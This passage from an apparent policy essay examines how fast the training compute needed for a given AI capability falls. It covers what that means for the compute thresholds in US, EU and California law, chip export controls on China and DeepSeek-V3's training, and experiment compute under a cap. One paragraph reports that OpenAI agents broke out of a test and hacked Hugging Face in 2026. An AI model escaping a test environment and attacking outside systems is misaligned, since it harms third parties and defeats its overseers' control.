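| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Benchmark scores of the best models | about 6 |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least compute to match an earlier score | 16 to 60 |

Treaty negotiators would need the frontier rate to judge whether the best models would keep improving under a limit, and the catch-up rate to judge how long a limit could keep a known capability from developers with less compute. For the catch-up rate, a planning figure of 10 to 20 seems reasonable to me, since Scher and the critic both ended up in or near that range despite disagreeing over method.

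### The case for a much lower figure

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that all of these figures give too much credit to algorithms. Its author, who admits to having no experience training language models, divides the gains by source. The essay sets aside the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. It estimates that all other changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold saving, or about 30% a year.

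The author attributes much of the rest to better data, distillation and engineering that tailors programs to particular chips. Part of the measured gain comes from the Transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. Developers who scaled up Transformers without changing them would therefore have appeared to make steady algorithmic progress.

The essay tests this breakdown on nanochat, a small open-source model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly a 600-fold drop in seven years. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. These are guesses chosen to multiply to 600. Still, if the hardware figure is about right, everything else together improved 100-fold, or a little less than twofold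 a year. That is well below even the estimate of threefold a year, but models at GPT-2's level were already far behind the frontier when most of the improvements arrived.

Under a treaty's compute limit, a developer with better data can train a capable model as easily as one with a better learning algorithm, so there is little reason to leave data out of g. Engineering improvements mostly reduce the time chips sit idle and leave the number of operations in a training run about the same. They would therefore weaken a cap on chips but not a threshold in FLOP, and the gains stop once chips are fully busy. Distillation spreads existing capability without improving the best models, so it matters more for the catch-up rate than for the frontier.

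### The price of an answer falls faster

News reports often quote a different number, the fall in the price of using AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

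The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at an annualized rate of 75-fold. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one to offer a capability, and that competition then removes the premium. Prices fell faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold).

These figures track the price of running a model, so none of them is an estimate of g, which concerns the compute used to train one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives several reasons why prices fall faster. Chips get cheaper and companies change their margins. Developers can also use more compute in training to save compute in inference, by training a small model for longer than usual or distilling a large model into it. By one estimate the paper cites, using 10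 to 100 times more compute in training can cut the compute per answer tenfold. The price of an answer can therefore fall while the compute needed to train the model rises.

The same paper reports that Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate how much algorithms contributed to these prices. They looked only at open-weight models, because many companies can host them and competition keeps margins low, and they adjusted for cheaper hardware. On this measure, prices fell about 3.2-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 6.8). That is close to the pretraining estimate, though the essay on algorithmic progress attributes most of the fall to distillation.

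### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose that a capability takes C0 FLOP of training compute today. After t years, the compute needed for the same capability is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

The time for the compute requirement to fall from C0 to a lower amount C is log(C0/C) / log(g). The table applies this formula to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly factor g | Time for the requirement to halve | FLOP needed after one year | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
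|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 |

At the H100 speed assumed earlier, reducing the compute for a training run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would cut the number of chips needed to finish it in a month from 100,000 to 1,000. Inspectors can find a site with 100,000 H100s fairly easily, but 1,000 would fit in an ordinary commercial building. If g is 16, developers could achieve that reduction in about the time TSMC plans to spend bringing its new Tainan plant into production.

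The formula assumes a constant g, but there are signs that g has risen. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reports an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly in November 2026 as a year earlier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in previous years. Neither result gives a new value for g, because more compute also speeds up development and lowers loss. But both make me doubt that the low estimates, which rest on data up to 2023, still hold.

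The formula also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. In the equation for capability, this means b rises while k stays fixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the effect of compute on scores in a knowledge and reasoning test had changed over time, and found no statistically significant change. But every estimated change was positive, as one would expect if new methods helped large runs more, and the data may have been too sparse to confirm this. If some gains appear only at large scale, the compute requirement would fall more slowly than the table suggests once it reached the range of small clusters.

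The formula also sets no minimum on the compute a model needs. Taken literally, it implies that a single H100 could match today's 10^26-FLOP model with a year-long training run after about eight years of progress at a g of 3, or just over two years at a g of 60. That would be a nearly 8,000-fold saving, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues cautioned that their work gave no compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones. A hundredfold saving is more plausible, because it requires only one to three more years of progress at the rates measured since 2023.

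## Laws that fixed thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The United States, the European Union and California all set fixed training-compute thresholds in their AI rules between 2023 and 2025, even though the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. These rules allow developers to train models above the thresholds but require them to report to the government or take precautions.

### What each law requires and counts

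President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first threshold in October 2023, at 10^26 operations. As Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), developers of models above it had to tell the government about planned or ongoing training, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The order also set a hardware threshold by requiring reports on very large computing clusters. The order did not specify whether post-training counted toward the model threshold. The Commerce Department could change the thresholds without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

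The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Operations used in post-training count toward the total. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

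California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, went back to a threshold of 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what counts as catastrophic, including contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold, though from 2027 a state department must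 recommend each year whether it should.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). There is no federal equivalent.

### Why legislators chose a number of operations

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the practical case for counting operations. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a regulator can check it afterwards. Because large training runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also exempts small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler agreed that tests of a model's capabilities indicate danger better than compute does, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. They therefore wanted to use compute only as a first filter, and to base most precautions on evaluations of the models it selected.

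They knew that better algorithms would make the threshold a weaker filter, but expected this to happen gradually. They also thought regulators might have good reasons to raise the threshold, for example if models just above it turned out to be harmless, or if cheaper chips brought in so many small developers that oversight became a burden.

Their advice to leave post-training out of the compute count has held up less well. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, apart from one small robotics model. Yet they also cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Companies now use far more compute for reinforcement learning, so the broader counts in California and Europe look like the better choice.

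*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

### Frontier models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent gains in capability. According to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes post-training, so these models would not exceed the threshold even under California's broader count.

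SB 53 therefore probably doesn't treat most of the year's Claude models as frontier models. Anthropic is probably still covered, because the law applies to any developer with at least one model above 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, pointed out that the statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Claude Fable, used more than that. Anthropic would then have to publish its safety plan, but it would have to report incidents only for those larger models.

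In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed the law's compute threshold, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). Lowering that threshold might not have made the hack reportable, because SB 53 also requires a loss of control to cause death or bodily injury. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

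A threshold of 10^26 could still cover the most dangerous models if those need the most compute. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, a developer could match Fable 5.0 today with 10^26 FLOP, which is the legal limit. These are rough estimates from an outsider, who had also put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 and cut that estimate to about a quarter after the disclosure.

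Part of the uncertainty arises because the laws count every operation equally, regardless of its precision. Chips can do 8-bit arithmetic at least twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit kind, and by Nesov's figures more than four times as fast on Nvidia's newest design. Two month-long runs on the same chips could therefore have very different legal totals if they used different precisions.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending helps reconcile that claim with small training runs. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, and assuming rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or less than 2% of that bill. Most of the money must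 go to other things, such as serving customers, running experiments and training other models. A cap on chips would restrict these other uses, unlike a threshold on individual training runs.

### Lowering the number

Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家. A federal bill Anthropic drafted also used 10^25. After the draft leaked in October, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the bill put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

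The table shows how much progress a single tenfold cut in the threshold would offset. The middle column gives the compute a developer would need in December 2026 to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP when Newsom signed SB 53. The first two rows use estimates of progress at the frontier, and the third uses a catch-up rate.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed in December 2026 | How long a tenfold cut lasts |
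|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.2 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 3.8 × 10^24 | 10 months |

If California's legislature had tied its threshold to algorithmic progress, it would now be slightly above 10^25 operations at the frontier rates. A threshold reset to 10^25 would be out of date again in one to two years. A law could instead lower the threshold automatically on a schedule, but legislators would have to guess the rate. If they assumed a threefold fall each year and the true figure was sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

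David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, worries instead that a 10^25 threshold is too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that it is about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers. In an October post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St. in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

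The factor of 100 looks wrong for Anthropic, since Kaplan disclosed four days later that most of its 2026 models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold. The objection about small developers is stronger. At the same assumed rent, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and one of 10^24 about $1.4 million, which many startups can afford. If a threshold is lowered as a capability takes less compute to build, it will eventually cover everyone who can build that capability. This is justified if the capability is dangerous, but many of the developers covered will be building something harmless.

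### Letting an agency adjust it

An agency can update a threshold faster than a legislature can. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year, according to the California Legislature's text. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but the final law left changes to the legislature. Even with yearly updates, the compute needed for a given capability would fall three- to sixfold between updates. The agency could allow for that by setting each threshold low. The EU's procedure is, in theory, quick enough. Its longest period for objections is six months, and the compute requirement would fall by a factor of about 2.4 in that time if it were falling sixfold a year.

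A bigger problem is that regulators hear least about the models that would show the threshold was out of date. Companies usually keep their training compute secret, and a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations gives them no reason to report a model below it. Anthropic volunteered its figures despite what McCandlish described as a competitive disadvantage. A low threshold that triggered only a short report would give regulators this information without burdening small developers much.

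### Testing companies or capabilities instead

SB 53 already combines its compute threshold with a revenue test of $500 million for the heavier duties. A test of company size doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve, and a company that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute will meet almost any such test. But a new company may have a powerful model and little revenue, and a developer that catches up cheaply may never earn $500 million. Measures of spending or investment would cover some of these companies. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of scale, including valuation, capital raised and research spending. It also has a separate capability requirement and lets a commission adjust its compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

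Of the possible thresholds, a capability test measures the danger most directly. Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described an initiative under which a new state commission would set the capability threshold, so the legislature wouldn't need to rewrite the law for each generation of models. The commission would still have to replace its tests often, since most benchmarks stay useful for only a year or two. It could also apply them only after a developer had trained at least part of a model, which is why Heim and Koessler preferred compute as a first filter. A low compute threshold could identify models early, and capability tests could then determine what their developers must do.

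California may be moving that way. In November 2026, the state published recommendations that it set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would also gain the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The compute threshold would matter less if every company had to meet the standards.

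A poorly chosen threshold does less harm in a reporting law than it would in a treaty that bans large training runs, as some draft treaties would. If SB 53 misses a model, California loses a report, but a treaty threshold set too high would make it legal to train a model that the parties meant to prevent, and every developer would have a strong reason to look for methods that stay under the threshold. Governments would also find the number harder to correct in a treaty. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a threshold chosen at the start of talks that lasted two and a half years, as SALT I's did, would be almost 90 times too high by the signing.

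## Chip export controls on China and DeepSeek's models

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. China never agreed to these export controls, but they are the closest real test of limiting one slow-changing input to AI while the others keep changing. Chinese developers lost legal access to the best chips and still produced models within months of the best American ones. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

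### How long each rule lasted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. Sellers needed a license to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Large training runs need both, because thousands of chips must constantly share results. But a chip that stayed under either limit needed no license. About a month later Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links. In early 2023 it added the H800, which does most AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data less than half as fast.

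BIS closed that gap on October 17, 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, so fast arithmetic alone was enough to require a license, and added a test of arithmetic speed per unit of chip area. These changes ended legal sales of the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory, so it suits inference better than training. The Biden administration also extended the restrictions to other countries, including some in the Middle East (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

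US policy on chip exports changed several times in 2025. The Trump administration withdrew a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In April it began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in July it promised to grant those licenses, and in August it agreed to take 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw little strategic logic in the H200 decision, since Trump did not seem to have received anything from China in return.

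Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. If Nvidia delivered them all, the chips together would have more than two and a half times the computing power of the largest data center in May 2026.

The latest rule restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could legally rent chips in foreign data centers even if it could not buy them. BIS (2026) announced the new rule on November 15. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect four days later and requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" compute to Chinese-owned companies. It also requires licenses for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because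 buyers there might pass them on.

| Rule or decision | Date | What changed next | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links | October 2022 | Nvidia offered the A800 | about 1 month |
| Link-speed test dropped | October 2023 | Nvidia took orders for the H20 | about 4 months |
| License for the H20 | April 2025 | Government promised to grant licenses | 3 months |
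| H20 sales for a share of revenue | August 2025 | Trump approved the H200 | 4 months |
| H200 sales allowed | December 2025 | BIS restricted rented chips | 11 months |

BIS took a year to restrict the A800 and H800, even though it could rewrite the rule on its own. The parties to a treaty would have to agree with each other on such a change.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The whole training process took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on that cluster. In pretraining, the model read 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per token for each weight in use:

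6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10^24, which is about a third of the EU's threshold.

DeepSeek saved the most computation by using only part of the model at a time. Most of V3's weights are in "experts", small blocks that each process only some of the text. For every token, a component called a router picks 8 experts out of 256, and a shared expert processes every token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), only about one-eighteenth of the model is active at once. If the router keeps picking the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them are idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek slightly lowers the router's score for an overloaded expert and raises it for an underused one.

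V3 also saves memory by compressing the record that a language model keeps of every earlier token. The model refers back to this record as it writes, and in a long text the record takes up a lot of memory. V3 stores the compressed version and reconstructs the details when it needs them. This mainly helps with inference, since a chip with more free memory can serve more users at once.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which save memory and time. It kept higher precision where small errors would build up.

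The H800's slow links were still a problem, because experts on different chips must exchange large amounts of data. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit. They also saved enough memory to avoid a common method of splitting a model across chips, one that depends on very fast links. These techniques made up for much of the link speed lost to the 2022 rule.

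These methods would help a developer stay within different treaty limits. Sparse experts reduce the number of operations, which helps with either a compute threshold or a cap on chips. Low precision and better scheduling save chip time but not operations, so they help only with a cap on chips. The compressed memory mostly lets a fixed stock of chips serve more users.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times as many as V3. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and both models were trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. V3's sparse experts can therefore account for nearly all of the difference in chip time. However, the comparison favors V3 because Llama used an unusually large amount of compute for its capability.

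GPT-4 gives a better idea of how V3 fits the general trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about six times as much as V3. If efficiency improved threefold a year, developers would have needed about a seventh of the compute to match GPT-4 by the time V3 appeared. V3 surpassed GPT-4, with an updated version from March 2025 scoring 137 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, against 126 for the original GPT-4. V3 was therefore somewhat ahead of the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress, but well within the range of estimates. Export controls may have encouraged DeepSeek to economize, but they aren't needed to explain its results.

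### What the $5.6 million paid for

Many accounts say that DeepSeek built a frontier model for less than $6 million. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares $5–6 million for V3 with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek got its figure of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in its report that this covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model whose outputs V3 learned from in post-training.

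The figure is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to repeat the final run, if someone already had the finished recipe and could rent the chips. Developing the recipe cost more. Buying the cluster would also cost more, about $61 million for 2,048 H800s at $30,000 each. A cap on chips would restrict the earlier experiments as well as the final run.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models in 2026 range from under two months to about eight months. Most of them measure the time since an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese one.

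| Comparison | Date | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models only two months old. The gap between V4 and American models was largest on tests that developers could not have prepared for. On a private software test, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%, while on a public set of science questions they scored 90% and 96%. CAISI belongs to the department that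 runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the outcome, but it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 found that the answer depended on the index used. Artificial Analysis's index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 is very good. Epoch AI's index covers a broader range, and on its hardest mathematics test K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that K3 was significantly worse than the most recent frontier models at hacking tasks.

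Even the longer estimates of the lag may be too short. When Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic had already given selected partners a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Chinese developers would match it around March 2027, 11 months after its launch, if scaling01's trend lines hold.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage of a test score instead. Caixin Global (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index in April. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of about 3% the lowest on record. These figures can't all belong to one series. They are also a poor measure of how far behind China is in time, because two models can differ by a few points on an easy test and by much more on a hard one.

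The most recent report, Ahmed's (2026) *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag higher, at up to nine months, and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. For the period up to the summer, the best-supported figure seems to be about five months on a broad index.

A fixed lag in months also represents a larger gap in capability than it used to. When the length of task that models could complete doubled about every seven months, a seven-month lag was one doubling. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the same lag is nearly two doublings.

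### Did efficiency make up for the missing chips?

One reading of this history is that the controls failed. Chinese developers had fewer and worse chips, but they found ways to use less compute and stayed within months of the frontier. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded after Kimi K3 that China had caught up.

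Epoch AI's data contain some of the best evidence for this reading. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 took an estimated 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 137. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, took about a quarter more and scored 145. V3 had scored 11 points above GPT-4, and Chinese developers gained another 8 in under eight months with little extra training compute. Some of the gain came from teaching models to reason at length, which takes more compute at inference, and some may have come from distillation.

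On the other reading, the controls worked but took time to have an effect. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China for only about seven months in 2023, and DeepSeek presumably bought its chips then. V3 came out 14 months after the rule that banned those sales. Chips remain useful for years, so V3 shows what Chinese developers could do with chips bought before the stricter rule.

Chinese developers also say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to having less training compute than leading closed models. Companies have an interest in complaining about restrictions, but Chinese companies also ordered 2 million H200s and rented chips abroad, which they would have had little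 reason to do if efficiency had made up for the missing chips.

The size of the compute gap fits this second reading fairly well. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that strict enforcement would widen the 2027 gap between the compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms from 6-fold to 12-fold. If the compute needed to match a known capability falls 16-fold a year, the median catch-up rate that Scher found, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute could match the leader after log(6) / log(16) years, or about eight months. With a twelfth, it would need about 11 months.

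The match with CAISI's eight months may be partly luck, since Rhodium compares national totals rather than single training runs. By the same calculation, doubling the compute gap adds about three months to the lag, which then stays constant unless the gap widens again. Whether the United States can keep widening the gap depends largely on how fast China can build its own chips. With strict enforcement, Rhodium expects the gap in 2030 to be 17-fold if Chinese production grows slowly and 5-fold if it grows quickly.

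The two readings are compatible. Efficiency let Chinese developers keep advancing, which fits Josephson's argument that controls slow progress without halting it. The shortage of chips probably kept them some months behind. That lag has not clearly widened since 2023, which counts against a strong delayed effect. However, the United States kept letting chips through, so the effect of strict controls is still unknown.

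### Why a mutual limit might work differently

The controls restricted China but not the United States. American companies kept adding chips, and Chinese developers could learn from what those companies did with them. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google had used sparse experts in translation models in 2020, and that the French company Mistral had used them in its Mixtral model, released before DeepSeek's V3. The controls didn't stop DeepSeek from reading about this work. If a treaty held every country to the same amount of compute, there would be no better-equipped leader to learn from, so progress at the frontier would probably be slower than China's was in catching up. But American researchers would have much more reason to look for ways to use less compute.

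Chinese developers also got around the controls by using smuggled chips and renting others abroad, so how much compute they had is uncertain. Rhodium describes Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department put the firm on a trade blacklist in November 2026, after months of delay. Where the controls failed because buyers evaded them, that failure is weak evidence against a limit that both governments had agreed to let inspectors check. A treaty would give China a reason to help find chips hidden in other countries, though not necessarily those hidden in China.

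### Using the controls to get a deal

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower AI development but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while trying to widen the American lead. The American argument is that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. But if controls only hold China in second place, China has little reason to join an agreement that would keep it there permanently.

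*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an October article by Salib and Simon Goldstein (Salib, 2026), argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently behind, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Trade restrictions would then be a bargaining tool, and China could avoid them by agreeing to limits that also bind American companies.

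The plan depends on the second reading of the controls. If better algorithms could fully replace chips, a threat to withhold chips would have little force. China's demand for H200s suggests that the threat has force for now, but every chip delivered and every new Chinese chip plant weakens it. China would also have to believe that the United States would carry out the threat and that it would lift the restrictions after a deal. Recent U.S. decisions support neither belief. Washington promised licenses for the H20 three months after restricting it, then approved a much better chip without an obvious concession in return.

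## Whether algorithms keep improving when compute stops growing

The export controls restricted only one side, so they can't show what would happen under a mutual limit. If a treaty stopped compute from growing everywhere, further gains would have to come mostly from better algorithms. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If those experiments have to keep getting bigger, a cap on chips would also slow improvement in algorithms and could remain effective for years, but if small experiments are enough, the cap would only delay progress.

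Nobody has observed a freeze. Every measurement of algorithmic progress comes from years when compute was growing quickly, so the evidence is indirect.

### What it took to find past improvements

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the original research experiments. Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips for only a short time.

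Most of the amounts are tiny by today's standards. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. At the speed assumed earlier, a single H100 could repeat them in 28 hours. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the Transformer's main calculations, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no computation. They produce the same mathematical result as an older method, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Such improvements can still need a lot of hardware. The developers of ZeRO, which divides the memory used in training among many chips, tested it on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

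Barnett then asked how many of these improvements researchers could have developed under a strict cap. A limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, roughly 10^21 FLOP or a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold, would have ruled out only about half. So would a limit of eight H100s per developer. The Transformer could have been developed within either limit. A treaty that let companies keep their present data centers would have obstructed very little of this work.

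However, algorithmic improvements are taking more compute to develop. Among those that took a significant amount, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If this continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A company with 100,000 H100s could complete about 100 of these a month. If its chips stayed the same and the FLOP needed per improvement kept growing at the same rate, it could complete only about six a month by 2031.

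Researchers may not need the extra compute. Barnett found that projects with more hardware also used more operations, but researchers may run bigger experiments just because they have bigger clusters. Under a cap, they could go back to smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

The catalog also leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each improvement, and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps in a large model. It doesn't cover post-training or the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Finding improvements could therefore take much more compute than the catalog suggests, so Barnett's result is better evidence that small experiments can produce good ideas than that they are enough to turn those ideas into frontier models.

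### Methods that pay off only in large runs

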